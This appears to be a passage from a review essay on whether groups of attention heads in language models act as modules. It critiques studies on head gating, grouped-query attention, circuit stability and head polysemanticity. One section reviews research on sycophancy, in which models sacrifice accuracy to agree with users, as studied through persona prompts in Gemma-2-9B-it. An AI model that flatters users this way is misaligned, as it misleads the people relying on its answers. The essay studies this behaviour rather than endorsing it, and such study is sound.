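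In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found heads that look alike on average but differ in individual cases. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each prompt contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image for the model to label. Each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training. By the end, the model had memorised each character's label, but it used this knowledge only to choose between the two labels in the prompt.

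All eight heads in layer 2 attended from the final image to the right label and copied it. Averaged over prompts, their attention patterns looked the same, with about 80% of the attention on that label. But two heads could attend quite differently on individual prompts, which the average hid.

The researchers then sharpened one head's attention to whichever label it already favoured. This improved performance when the other heads in layer 2 were inactive, but often worsened it when they were active. Singh and colleagues conclude that the heads interact non-additively, unlike the induction heads in their earlier work, and suggest that the layer stores its 12,800 rules in superposition. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

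This experiment doesn't establish an interaction in the logits. Layer 2 is the last layer and the model has no MLPs, so apart from any final normalisation, the heads' contributions to the logits must sum. Suppose three heads contribute 0.3, 0.3 and −0.4 to the right label's lead, for a total of 0.2. If sharpening changes the last contribution to −0.9, the total falls to −0.3 and the model makes an error, even though the contributions still sum.

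The result suggests that the eight heads make different mistakes and correct one another's, so they aren't simply copies. Ablating pairs of heads and measuring the logits would show whether they also interact in a stronger sense.

The combined effect of the heads in layer 2 also depends on layer 1. Earlier in training, heads in layer 1 attended from each label to the image before it and, together with layer 2, formed an induction circuit that could copy even a new label. Later, the heads in layer 1 attended from each label to itself, and the model relied on the labels it had memorised. Layer 2 changed little during this transition. When Singh and colleagues put its final weights into earlier versions of the model, every version from after the heads had first formed behaved as it originally had.

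### Training a gate for every head

Large models have too many heads for researchers to test every combination. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use training to search for heads that a model can do without. They multiply the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ by a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, just before the output matrix. They leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust only the gates, minimising

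$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first sum measures how badly the model predicts the right text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ rises with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ favours open gates and a negative $\lambda$ favours closed ones. This preference is weak enough that prediction remains the main goal. Without it, an open gate could mean either that the head is useful or just that closing the gate makes no difference.

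The researchers first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From there, they run one fit with a positive $\lambda$, which gives gates $G^+$, and another with a negative $\lambda$, which gives $G^-$. Comparing $G^+$ with $G^-$ shows what kind of role each head has.

| Role | Gate in $G^+$ | Gate in $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the head helps | open | open | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: the head does harm | closed | closed | $1 - G^+$ |
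| Irrelevant: the head makes little difference | open | closed | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

The researchers checked these scores by using the gates in $G^+$ and comparing the model's predictions with individual heads switched on and off. Removing heads with high facilitation scores made the predictions worse, removing those with high interference scores improved them, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

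Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on syntax, common sense and mathematics. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds. The table gives the range over the four models. A head counts as facilitating or interfering if its score was at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one |
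|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. On syntax, however, fewer than 2% of heads in each model tested were facilitating in every run.

In the fit that favours closed gates, the heads left open form a smaller set that can still perform the task. Different runs found different sets with little overlap, so the researchers infer that the models contain many sufficient sub-circuits. They also infer that individual heads have low modularity, meaning that what a head does for the task depends on which other heads are active.

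### Could simple redundancy give the same result?

Interchangeable heads could produce much of the pattern. If two heads are interchangeable, a fit that favours closed gates will keep one head's gate open and close the other's, and the choice may be random. Each head is then facilitating in about half the runs. The probability that a given head is facilitating in all ten runs is about 0.1%, even though the model always needs one of the two.

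The facilitation results alone don't require heads whose function changes with context, because interchangeable heads could produce similar figures for syntax. Suppose 1% of heads are indispensable, 27% are irrelevant and the other 72% belong to sets of three interchangeable heads, of which each run keeps one at random. A single run would mark 1% + 24% = 25% of heads as facilitating, and Nam and colleagues report that about 26% had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on syntax. Over ten runs, about 72% of heads would be facilitating at least once and 1% every time, and both figures fall within the ranges in the table.

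The interference results are harder to explain this way. A spare head should do no harm when training favours keeping it. On syntax in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one run and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. These figures add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads were both. The corresponding minimum for the other models is between 19% and 29%. Since the two fits in a run rarely contradicted each other, most of these heads probably helped in one run and did harm in another.

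If two heads work together, closing one head's gate could make the other harmful. In the toy example with "keep", one head promotes "mind" after every "in", and the other cancels this unless "keep" came earlier. The second head is useful while the first is active, but if a run has closed the first head's gate, the second wrongly suppresses "mind", and closing its gate too improves the predictions. Individual heads can therefore have low modularity even if the group they form is modular.

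Some of the variation may also come from the fitting procedure. If the shared starting fit nearly closes a gate without good reason, the weak pressure to open gates may not reopen it, and the head will look harmful. The researchers' check compared heads within a particular set of gates, so it doesn't show how often another starting point would have led to a different but equally good set.

Nam and colleagues also found evidence that some functions are separable. In a contrastive version of the method, they trained gates to make a model fail at tasks explained through examples but succeed at the same tasks explained through instructions, and then did the reverse. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. On the sixth task too, performance collapsed with the format the gates were trained to disrupt, but often stayed close to normal with the other format.

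One exception was forming plurals, where gates meant to preserve instruction-following cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%, so the two functions seem to share some heads. In both this experiment and the main one, the sets of heads can span many layers.

The existing fits could help distinguish spares from partners within a layer. Over many seeds, the gates of two spares should tend to be open in different runs, and those of two partners to open and close together. Ten runs are too few to establish this for every pair of heads, but they could be used to choose candidates for joint ablation.

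## Can the measurement or the architecture produce a cluster by itself?

Researchers can use joint ablation to tell spares from partners, but only once they have a candidate group to test. They usually find candidates by noticing that several important heads are in one layer or have similar profiles. Unrelated heads can show such a pattern by chance, or because of shared keys and values, a mixture of prompts, or the settings of the method.

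### How often random heads share a layer

Suppose a researcher lists the ten most important heads for some task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Ten heads make 45 pairs. For any head, 11 of the other 143 are in the same layer, so ten randomly chosen heads would include on average

$$45 \times \frac{11}{143} \approx 3.5$$

same-layer pairs. We can also work out how many of the ten heads, $X$, fall in one particular layer. The probability of three or more is

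$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \frac{\binom{12}{k}\binom{132}{10-k}}{\binom{144}{10}} \approx 0.038$$

If ten heads are drawn at random, a layer chosen in advance holds three or more of them about 4% of the time. But researchers rarely choose the layer in advance, so all 12 layers count. The expected number of layers with at least three heads is 12 × 0.038 = 0.46, and about 42% of random draws contain at least one such layer. So a list of ten heads with three in one layer is very weak evidence of a group.

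Chance could also explain the same-layer heads in the known circuit for choosing the right name. Two of its three main name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, share a layer, but three random heads would include a same-layer pair 22% of the time. The whole circuit has 26 heads, and 26 random heads would form 25 such pairs on average.

These figures are based on the assumption that important heads are equally likely to be anywhere in the model. But many functions are concentrated at a certain depth, so the figures can understate how often heads share a layer by chance. If all ten heads come from the last four layers, we should expect 10.5 same-layer pairs, and at least one layer must contain three or more of the heads.

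A permutation test can account for depth. The researcher repeatedly replaces each selected head with a random one from the same layer, keeping the number of selected heads in each layer fixed. The number of same-layer pairs therefore never changes, so the test needs another measure of cooperation, such as the average interaction under joint ablation. The researcher then checks whether the proposed group scores higher on that measure than the random groups.

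A layer of 12 heads has only 220 possible trios, so a researcher can test them all. If the proposed trio ranks first, the p-value is 1/220, or about 0.5%. But if the researcher searched all 12 layers for the best trio, a strict correction multiplies the p-value by 12, to about 5.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Choosing the trio by attribution and testing it by joint ablation avoids the search. The test is also more powerful in larger models, since a layer of 32 heads has 4,960 trios.

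### Heads that share keys and values

Under grouped-query attention, some heads in a layer are connected by the architecture itself, because they share keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most damaging, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took. The last row uses only facts that all three models in a family knew.

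| Task | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | more than 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in very few heads, and that attention type matters more than model size.

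However, a single ablation can affect more query heads in Qwen than in Pythia. As Venkatesh points out, ablating one set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 query heads share two sets, so each ablation can disrupt six heads. The six ablations for induction could therefore affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 ablated in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set, so six ablations could affect up to 42, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. By this count, induction may be no more concentrated in Qwen than in Pythia. The difference in factual recall would remain, since six or seven heads are still far fewer than 50 or 93.

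Ablating keys or values that several query heads share can also produce a cluster directly. On the name task, the heat map for Qwen2.5-1.5B has a bright band across layer 0, which Venkatesh attributes to the sharing. Anyone unaware of the sharing could mistake the band for a large head group. Ablating each query head's own output, just before the output matrix, avoids this problem because it leaves the shared keys and values unchanged.

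The band's location is also a problem. In the two larger Qwen models, the head whose ablation did the most damage was in layer 0 for both the name task and factual recall, and removing attention from the first layer may simply damage everything that follows. Venkatesh's control on the name task can't rule this out, because it ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. Measuring the effect of the same layer-0 ablation on ordinary text would test whether the damage is general.

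The size of the bottleneck is also uncertain. The paper gives a remaining accuracy of 1.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but attributes it in one place to ablating a single set of keys and values and in another to ablating the whole layer. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text reports eight ablations, but the table reports one. The two families differ in their training data and tokenizers, and Venkatesh gave them factual questions in different prompt formats. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of the architecture would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

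Sharing could make heads look alike under other measurements too. Two heads with the same keys and values read the same information from a token whenever they both attend to it, and both may attend strongly to a token whose key stands out. Their attribution profiles could therefore be correlated even if later layers never use their outputs together. The heads still have separate queries and output matrices, so they won't necessarily look alike. A researcher can test for this effect by comparing the proposed group with other heads that use the same keys and values. If those heads are equally similar to one another, the architecture is enough to explain the similarity.

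The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B suggest that sharing keys and values matters but doesn't explain everything. Each layer of that model has 64 heads, divided into eight sets of eight that share keys and values. The three countdown heads in layer 18 all belong to one set, which would happen only about 1% of the time with three heads picked at random from a layer. But none of the other five heads in that set moved a noticeable amount of information about the target length.

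### Averages over different prompts

Averaging attribution scores over many prompts can group heads that are never active together. Suppose head A contributes 2 to the right answer on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, and head B contributes nothing on the first half and 2 on the rest. Both average 1, so both would pass a threshold below 1 and be included in the circuit, although they never contribute on the same prompt.

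Clustering heads by their profiles can also group heads just because they respond to the same kind of text. Suppose two heads each contribute about 2 on questions and about 0 on statements, and within each type of text their contributions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. If half the prompts are questions and half are statements, the correlation between the heads is 0.8, which would put them in the same cluster under most rules. Among questions alone, the correlation is zero, so there is no evidence of any closer connection between the heads.

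How much this matters depends on how far a model's computation varies between prompts for the same task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied this with ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for every prompt. Like the earlier work of Franco and Crovella, it uses the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix. To explain why a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ takes these steps:

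1. It splits the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. It projects each output onto each singular vector, which gives a long list of candidate signals.
3. It ranks the signals by their influence on the attention weight and removes them from the top until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals count as the cause of the attention.
4. It does the same for the token being attended to, and then for the heads that sent the signals.

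The researchers ran ACC++ on the task of choosing the right name, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They clustered the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to whether the right name came first or second, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording.

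The name mover L9H9 took part in both GPT-2 clusters but received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 attended to it. When the right name came first, L9H9 relied on more general cues about repeated structure. The summed signals it received in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity. Averaging over both orders would group all the heads that supply L9H9 into one circuit and hide that they belong to two mechanisms.

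The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model both wrote and judged the descriptions. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed the researchers' interpretability test, and in Gemma-2 2B, 31% did.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a similar split on a different task, choosing a singular or plural verb. They extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase the task in countless ways.

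They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which might have forced different templates to use the same circuit. The overlap between templates increased, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, by a comparable amount in one comparison. The circuits may therefore share more components without sharing a mechanism.

These results suggest that researchers studying head groups should cluster the prompts before clustering the heads, and check that the proposed group appears within a single cluster of prompts.

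### When repeating the search gives a different circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample and should be reported with its uncertainty. When they patched individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was around half the mean effect. When they used a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

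Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on 100 random resamples of each dataset, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of the same size means sharing about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8, which corresponds to sharing about 89%.

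Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher index, 0.799, although Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between some templates. These results can both hold because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. Averages over similar mixtures of prompts can agree even if the individual circuits differ.

The circuit found also depends on the researcher's settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about predicting a later year, summing the scores and replacing activations with an average gave a circuit of 28 connections. Taking the median of the scores and replacing activations with those from another prompt gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, for an index of 0.086. The index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, so part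 of the difference is due to size.

On the name task, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so we can infer little from their instability about circuits that work.

Some of the variation comes from the approximation rather than the model. A widely used method changes the input from one prompt to the other in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then add up the results. Suppose an activation stays constant in the first half, where the gradient is 0, and rises by 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 4. The new method gives the true effect, 4, while the older one gives 2. In their experiments, circuits from different samples overlapped at least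 as much under the new method as under the older one, and often more.

An index over connections is only an indirect guide to head groups, because a head can keep its role while its connections change. A better measure would be how often the heads are selected together. If each of three heads appears in 80% of the circuits, and they are selected independently, all three should appear together in about 51%. A rate close to 80% would suggest that the heads are selected or left out together, while a rate well below 51% would suggest that they replace one another.

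Even a large structural difference between circuits need not mean that the model does anything different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. It used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three searches per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, which could easily suggest that some components specialise in rare words.

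But connections found in only one band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and the tests separated the two.

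This is also a reason to be cautious about the sentence templates. Wu and colleagues' main evidence is that circuits for different templates share few connections. Running the circuit for one template on sentences from another would show whether the difference matters. The ACC++ result is stronger here because the researchers also compared the signals the heads received.

The copying study also shows that researchers sometimes test circuits loosely. If they keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, rather than only the selected connections, the circuit's measured accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher. A proposed head group could pass such a test because of connections outside the proposed circuit.

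A cluster can persist when the prompts are resampled and still be false. Resampling exposes noise, but an error in the code or the effect of shared keys and values will be the same in every sample.

### Do even-numbered heads compare numbers?

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) makes an unusually strong claim about a group of heads in one layer. It concerns the well-known mistake of saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often makes. Sandoval reports that the model always made this mistake in a question-and-answer format and never when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

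Sandoval transplanted layer 10's attention from the format that worked into the one that failed. This repaired the answer every time, and the reverse transplant always caused the error. Transplants in layers 9 and 11 didn't work. Sandoval then transplanted subsets of the layer's 32 heads, using only even-numbered or only odd-numbered heads. Any eight even heads repaired the answer, seven or fewer never did, and odd heads failed even when all 16 were used.

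The design's strengths are that it intervenes on the heads directly, works in both directions, and compares the group with other heads in the same layer. If the results are right, layer 10 contains 16 interchangeable heads, any eight of which are enough.

Head numbers are arbitrary, so training has no obvious reason to give even and odd heads different jobs. If 16 of the 32 heads compare numbers, the probability that they happen to be all the even heads or all the odd heads is about 1 in 300 million. A head's number also doesn't indicate its role in another model. *LEMON* compares an attention measure associated with hallucination in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. At head 13 of layer 30, the measure is close to its maximum in Llama and vanishes in Mistral.

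Grouped-query attention makes a split between even- and odd-numbered heads even less likely. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that Llama-3.1-8B uses it. Neighbouring heads share keys and values, and any group size larger than one that divides the layer's 32 heads equally is even. Heads 0 and 1 are therefore in the same group, as are heads 2 and 3, and so on, so an even-odd split would divide every group.

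A coding error, such as the slicing mistake already seen in ablation code, could explain the pattern. Swapping heads 0 and 1, heads 2 and 3, and so on, together with their query and output weights, would test this. The swap leaves the model's function unchanged, but a real specialisation would move to the odd positions. If the even positions still repaired the answer, the pattern would come from the code.

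The paper also contradicts itself. One figure shows each even head on its own repairing the answer in 100% of trials, but a table gives single heads a success rate of 0%, and according to the text, seven heads are too few. An appendix presents the question-and-answer format as the prompt that works, but according to the main text it always fails. Another table gives error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs per model, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

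Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely token, and repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time. A thousand repetitions are therefore essentially one observation, and the reported 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% does not measure how well the transplant would work on other questions.

The evidence on other questions is thin. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and only two produced the error in the question-and-answer format. The transplant corrected the error for the pair 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. The paper nevertheless describes the intervention as successful for four of the five pairs.

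The reported scale of the subset experiment is also hard to believe. There are 65,535 ways to choose one or more of 16 heads, so testing every even set and every odd set 50 times takes about 6.6 million runs. The paper reports four to five hours of total computing time, which would require more than 360 runs per second with an 8-billion-parameter model processing one prompt at a time. Elsewhere it refers to "over 3000" trials in total, which suggests far fewer than 6.6 million runs.

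Sandoval explains the threshold of eight with five SAE features that must all be active. Each even head supplies two or three of them, so eight heads supposedly always cover all five and seven never do. But if every set of eight covers a given feature, at most seven of the 16 even heads can lack it, and a set of seven misses the feature only if it consists of exactly the seven heads that lack it. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could fail, yet according to the paper all of them do.

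A sharp threshold alone isn't surprising, because the answer flips as soon as one logit exceeds another. But every set of eight heads succeeds and every set of seven fails, which is surprising because it would require the 16 heads to contribute almost equally.

There seems to be no published replication or correction of the claim. Replacing the attention of layer 10 may well fix the model's answer to this one prompt, but that wouldn't single out any particular heads. A replication should include many pairs of numbers that the model gets wrong and measure the difference in logits as well as the answers. It should also test random sets that mix even and odd heads, which Sandoval did not try.

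## Does a head group amount to a module?

Suppose a group of heads passes the tests so far: the heads matter jointly, random heads from the same layer do worse, and the group appears within one kind of prompt. To count as a module, the group must also be largely independent. Other functions shouldn't need the same heads, and its own function shouldn't depend on heads outside the group.

### What a group explains better than its heads

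The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a good reason to treat groups of heads as the model's functional units. Later layers use the distance that these heads represent together, so predicting the model's behavior requires the sum of their outputs rather than any one head's output.

Some roles also keep the same heads when the input changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the connections shared by copying circuits for rare and common words involved a disproportionate number of copying heads. They involved every head labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m. The study sorts heads by role rather than by layer, so it is evidence that a role can keep the same heads, but not that a single layer contains a stable group.

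*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for pairs of tasks, separating the components found in both circuits from those found in only one. MLPs made up most of the shared part in every model, while attention heads appeared mainly in the task-specific parts of the larger circuits. This fits the idea that heads specialise, but a layer has one MLP and many heads, so two circuits are more likely to share an MLP than a head even if neither kind of component specialises.

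There are also theoretical reasons to expect specialisation. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model of how several heads learn. The heads don't specialise at first, but then align one after another with the separate signals hidden in the data. The researchers also note that many heads remain redundant in practice.

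### Independent functions can share heads

The opposing view is that a layer performs recognisable functions but has no natural parts at the level of heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* makes the clearest case for this view, using transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden processes, called factors, together generate each sequence. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate estimate of each factor and update it as new tokens arrive.

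The model's representation does have natural parts in this setting. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on such data store each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream. Each subspace has about two dimensions and is perpendicular to the others. The models did this even with residual streams of up to 480 dimensions, so a lack of space didn't force them to.

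One might therefore expect each factor to have its own head or group of heads, but the task doesn't require this. Let $P_n$ be the projection onto the subspace of factor $n$. The update of that factor at position $i$ depends on the heads only through

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, P_n W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x_j$$

This sum has to be right for every factor, but no single term in it does.

The study's measure, effective subspace attention, combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into one subspace. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version in which each head just multiplies the information about factor $n$ by a number $c_{n,h}$. The layer as a whole then treats factor $n$ as if a single head had moved it with the pattern

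$$E^{(n)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{n,h}\, A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

This has the same form as the attention pattern of a multitoken transcoder feature, with $c_{n,h}$ in place of the head loadings, but here the researchers know the subspaces in advance. In this invented example, two heads serve two factors.

| | Present token | One token back | Two tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
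| Attention of head 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Factor 1: 1.5 × head 1 − 0.5 × head 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Factor 2: 1.5 × head 2 − 0.5 × head 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Each factor gets exactly the pattern it requires, although neither head has that pattern. Two specialised heads, one with the third row as its attention and the other with the fourth, would pass the same output to later layers. A researcher who ablated head 1 in the mixed version would damage both factors and might conclude that the two functions depend on each other, but the effective patterns would show that they don't.

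Whether the trained models' heads specialised or shared factors depended partly on the eigenvalues of the transition matrix of the process that generated the data. These eigenvalues determine how quickly old information loses its value. If an eigenvalue is 0.7, the corresponding evidence from $k$ tokens ago counts for $0.7^k$ as much as new evidence. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) developed a theory of how the eigenvalues determine what attention heads do.

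The research group Simplex published a prediction of this kind before running the experiment. If two independent factors both have an eigenvalue of 0.7, one head should be enough for both, with attention to the token $k$ positions back proportional to $0.7^k$. If the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3, the model should use two heads. Evidence from three tokens back would have a weight of 0.34 for one factor and 0.03 for the other, so a shared attention pattern would suit neither.

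On this account, functions share heads when they need the same attention pattern, whether or not they have anything else in common. In a language model, a previous-token head could similarly serve the many unrelated functions that need information from the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues' finding that no query or key subcomponent lies in a single head also fits this account, although their method favours subcomponents that span heads.

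Some models in the factored-process study did develop specialised heads, so modules made of heads are still possible. But the study shows that independent functions don't guarantee separate heads, so researchers have to check each case. It also suggests that a module might be made of parts of heads. What head 1 writes into the subspace of factor 1 could belong to one module, and the rest of its output to another.

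Heads can divide the same work in different ways, which might also explain why they vary between training runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared language models trained from different random starting points. The residual stream was comparatively stable across runs, while heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In deeper layers, the unstable heads were more important than others in the same layer, so idle heads can't account for all of the variation. These results would be expected if training constrains the heads' sum more than the individual heads. But the study compares single heads, so it doesn't show whether a group's summed output is more stable than its members. Matching groups between runs would test this. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made heads more stable, so the amount of variation also depends on how the model is trained.

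### Three kinds of sycophancy in one model

Language models often sacrifice accuracy to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether different kinds of sycophancy use different heads. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to play a person who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, and combined each prompt with the same 948 social situations. The baseline was a neutral persona. The three "modes" are names for these prompts, and the researchers don't claim that the model has these motives.

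Jain and colleagues ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called a head selective for one of the three modes if ablating it changed the predictions for that mode more than 1.5 times as much as it changed them, on average, for the other two. They found 26 heads selective for the warm mode and none for the other two. They conclude that the warm mode has dedicated, organised heads, while the other two rely on a hub that all three modes share.

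A simpler explanation for the asymmetry could be that predictions in the warm mode are more sensitive to any ablation, in which case many heads would pass the test for that mode and few or none would pass for the others. The paper lists effects for six heads in layer 22, and ablating each of them changed the warm mode more than the other two. L22H10, one of the hub heads, has listed effects of 0.005 for the warm mode and 0.002 and 0.003 for the other two, a ratio of about 2, so it would seem to pass as selective for the warm mode even though the researchers use it as an example of a shared head. Dividing each head's effect on a mode by the average effect for that mode would correct for a general difference in sensitivity.

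Jain and colleagues also ablated pairs of heads in the warm mode:

| Pair | Joint effect | Sum of separate effects | Ratio | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | synergistic |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | synergistic |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | synergistic |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | redundant |
| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | redundant |
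| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | redundant |

These interpretations are hard to accept. If two heads are interchangeable, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, but this is the result for the pairs labelled synergistic. In the pairs labelled redundant, removing both heads did less damage than removing only the more important one. Two heads that push the prediction in opposite directions would produce this result, but two heads that back each other up would not.

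The KL divergence could also produce all these ratios without any interaction between the heads. For small changes in the logits, the divergence grows with the square of the change. If two heads shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, ablating both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, which gives a ratio of 2. If the shifts are equal and opposite, they cancel and the ratio is 0. All six pairs fall between these limits. Measuring the joint effect on the logits would show whether any of the heads interact.

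The proposed groups also account for little of the computation. For the warm mode, ablating the top ten heads together had 4.4% of the effect of ablating a full layer, and the figure was less than 2% for the other two modes.

The study's comparison between representations and heads is more informative. For the approval-seeking mode, adding eight directions to the residual stream in a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, yet no head was selective for this mode. As in the factored-process study, a function can have a compact representation without having a compact set of heads. But removing the main directions from the approval-seeking runs had little effect, so these directions can induce the behaviour but are not the only way the model produces it.

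### A head with three jobs and a head with one

If a head in a group also has unrelated functions, removing the group will damage them as well. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found such a head in Haiku while testing a tool for inspecting attention heads on a broad range of text. The head is one of those that help to measure the width of a finished line, and it does three things:

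- From a newline, it attends to an earlier newline. This is the behaviour known from the line-breaking study.
- Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". From "776", the head attends to "1".
- When the tokenizer splits a long word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the head often attends from the second part to the first.

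The last two could be one behaviour, since both connect pieces of something the tokenizer has split. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, because directions that vary a lot don't necessarily affect attention.

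The head's function is also narrower than its typical examples and feature attributions suggested. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

This head, at least, therefore doesn't belong exclusively to the line-width group, but its functions don't necessarily interfere with each other. A head can write in many directions, so later components can distinguish its functions by direction alone, whereas an MLP neuron writes in a single direction, and later components need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, but they haven't determined whether this one is.

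They suggest testing it by splitting the head into three smaller heads, each with one behaviour, and checking whether the three together reproduce the original output. If so, the smaller head that handles newlines could belong to a line-width module even though the whole head doesn't.

The second head, in the middle layers, can seem to have one function or several, depending on how the function is described. Kamath and colleagues had studied it on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. In HeadVis, none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text and when it continued a dialogue between two speakers. In all these cases, the head attended to something the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

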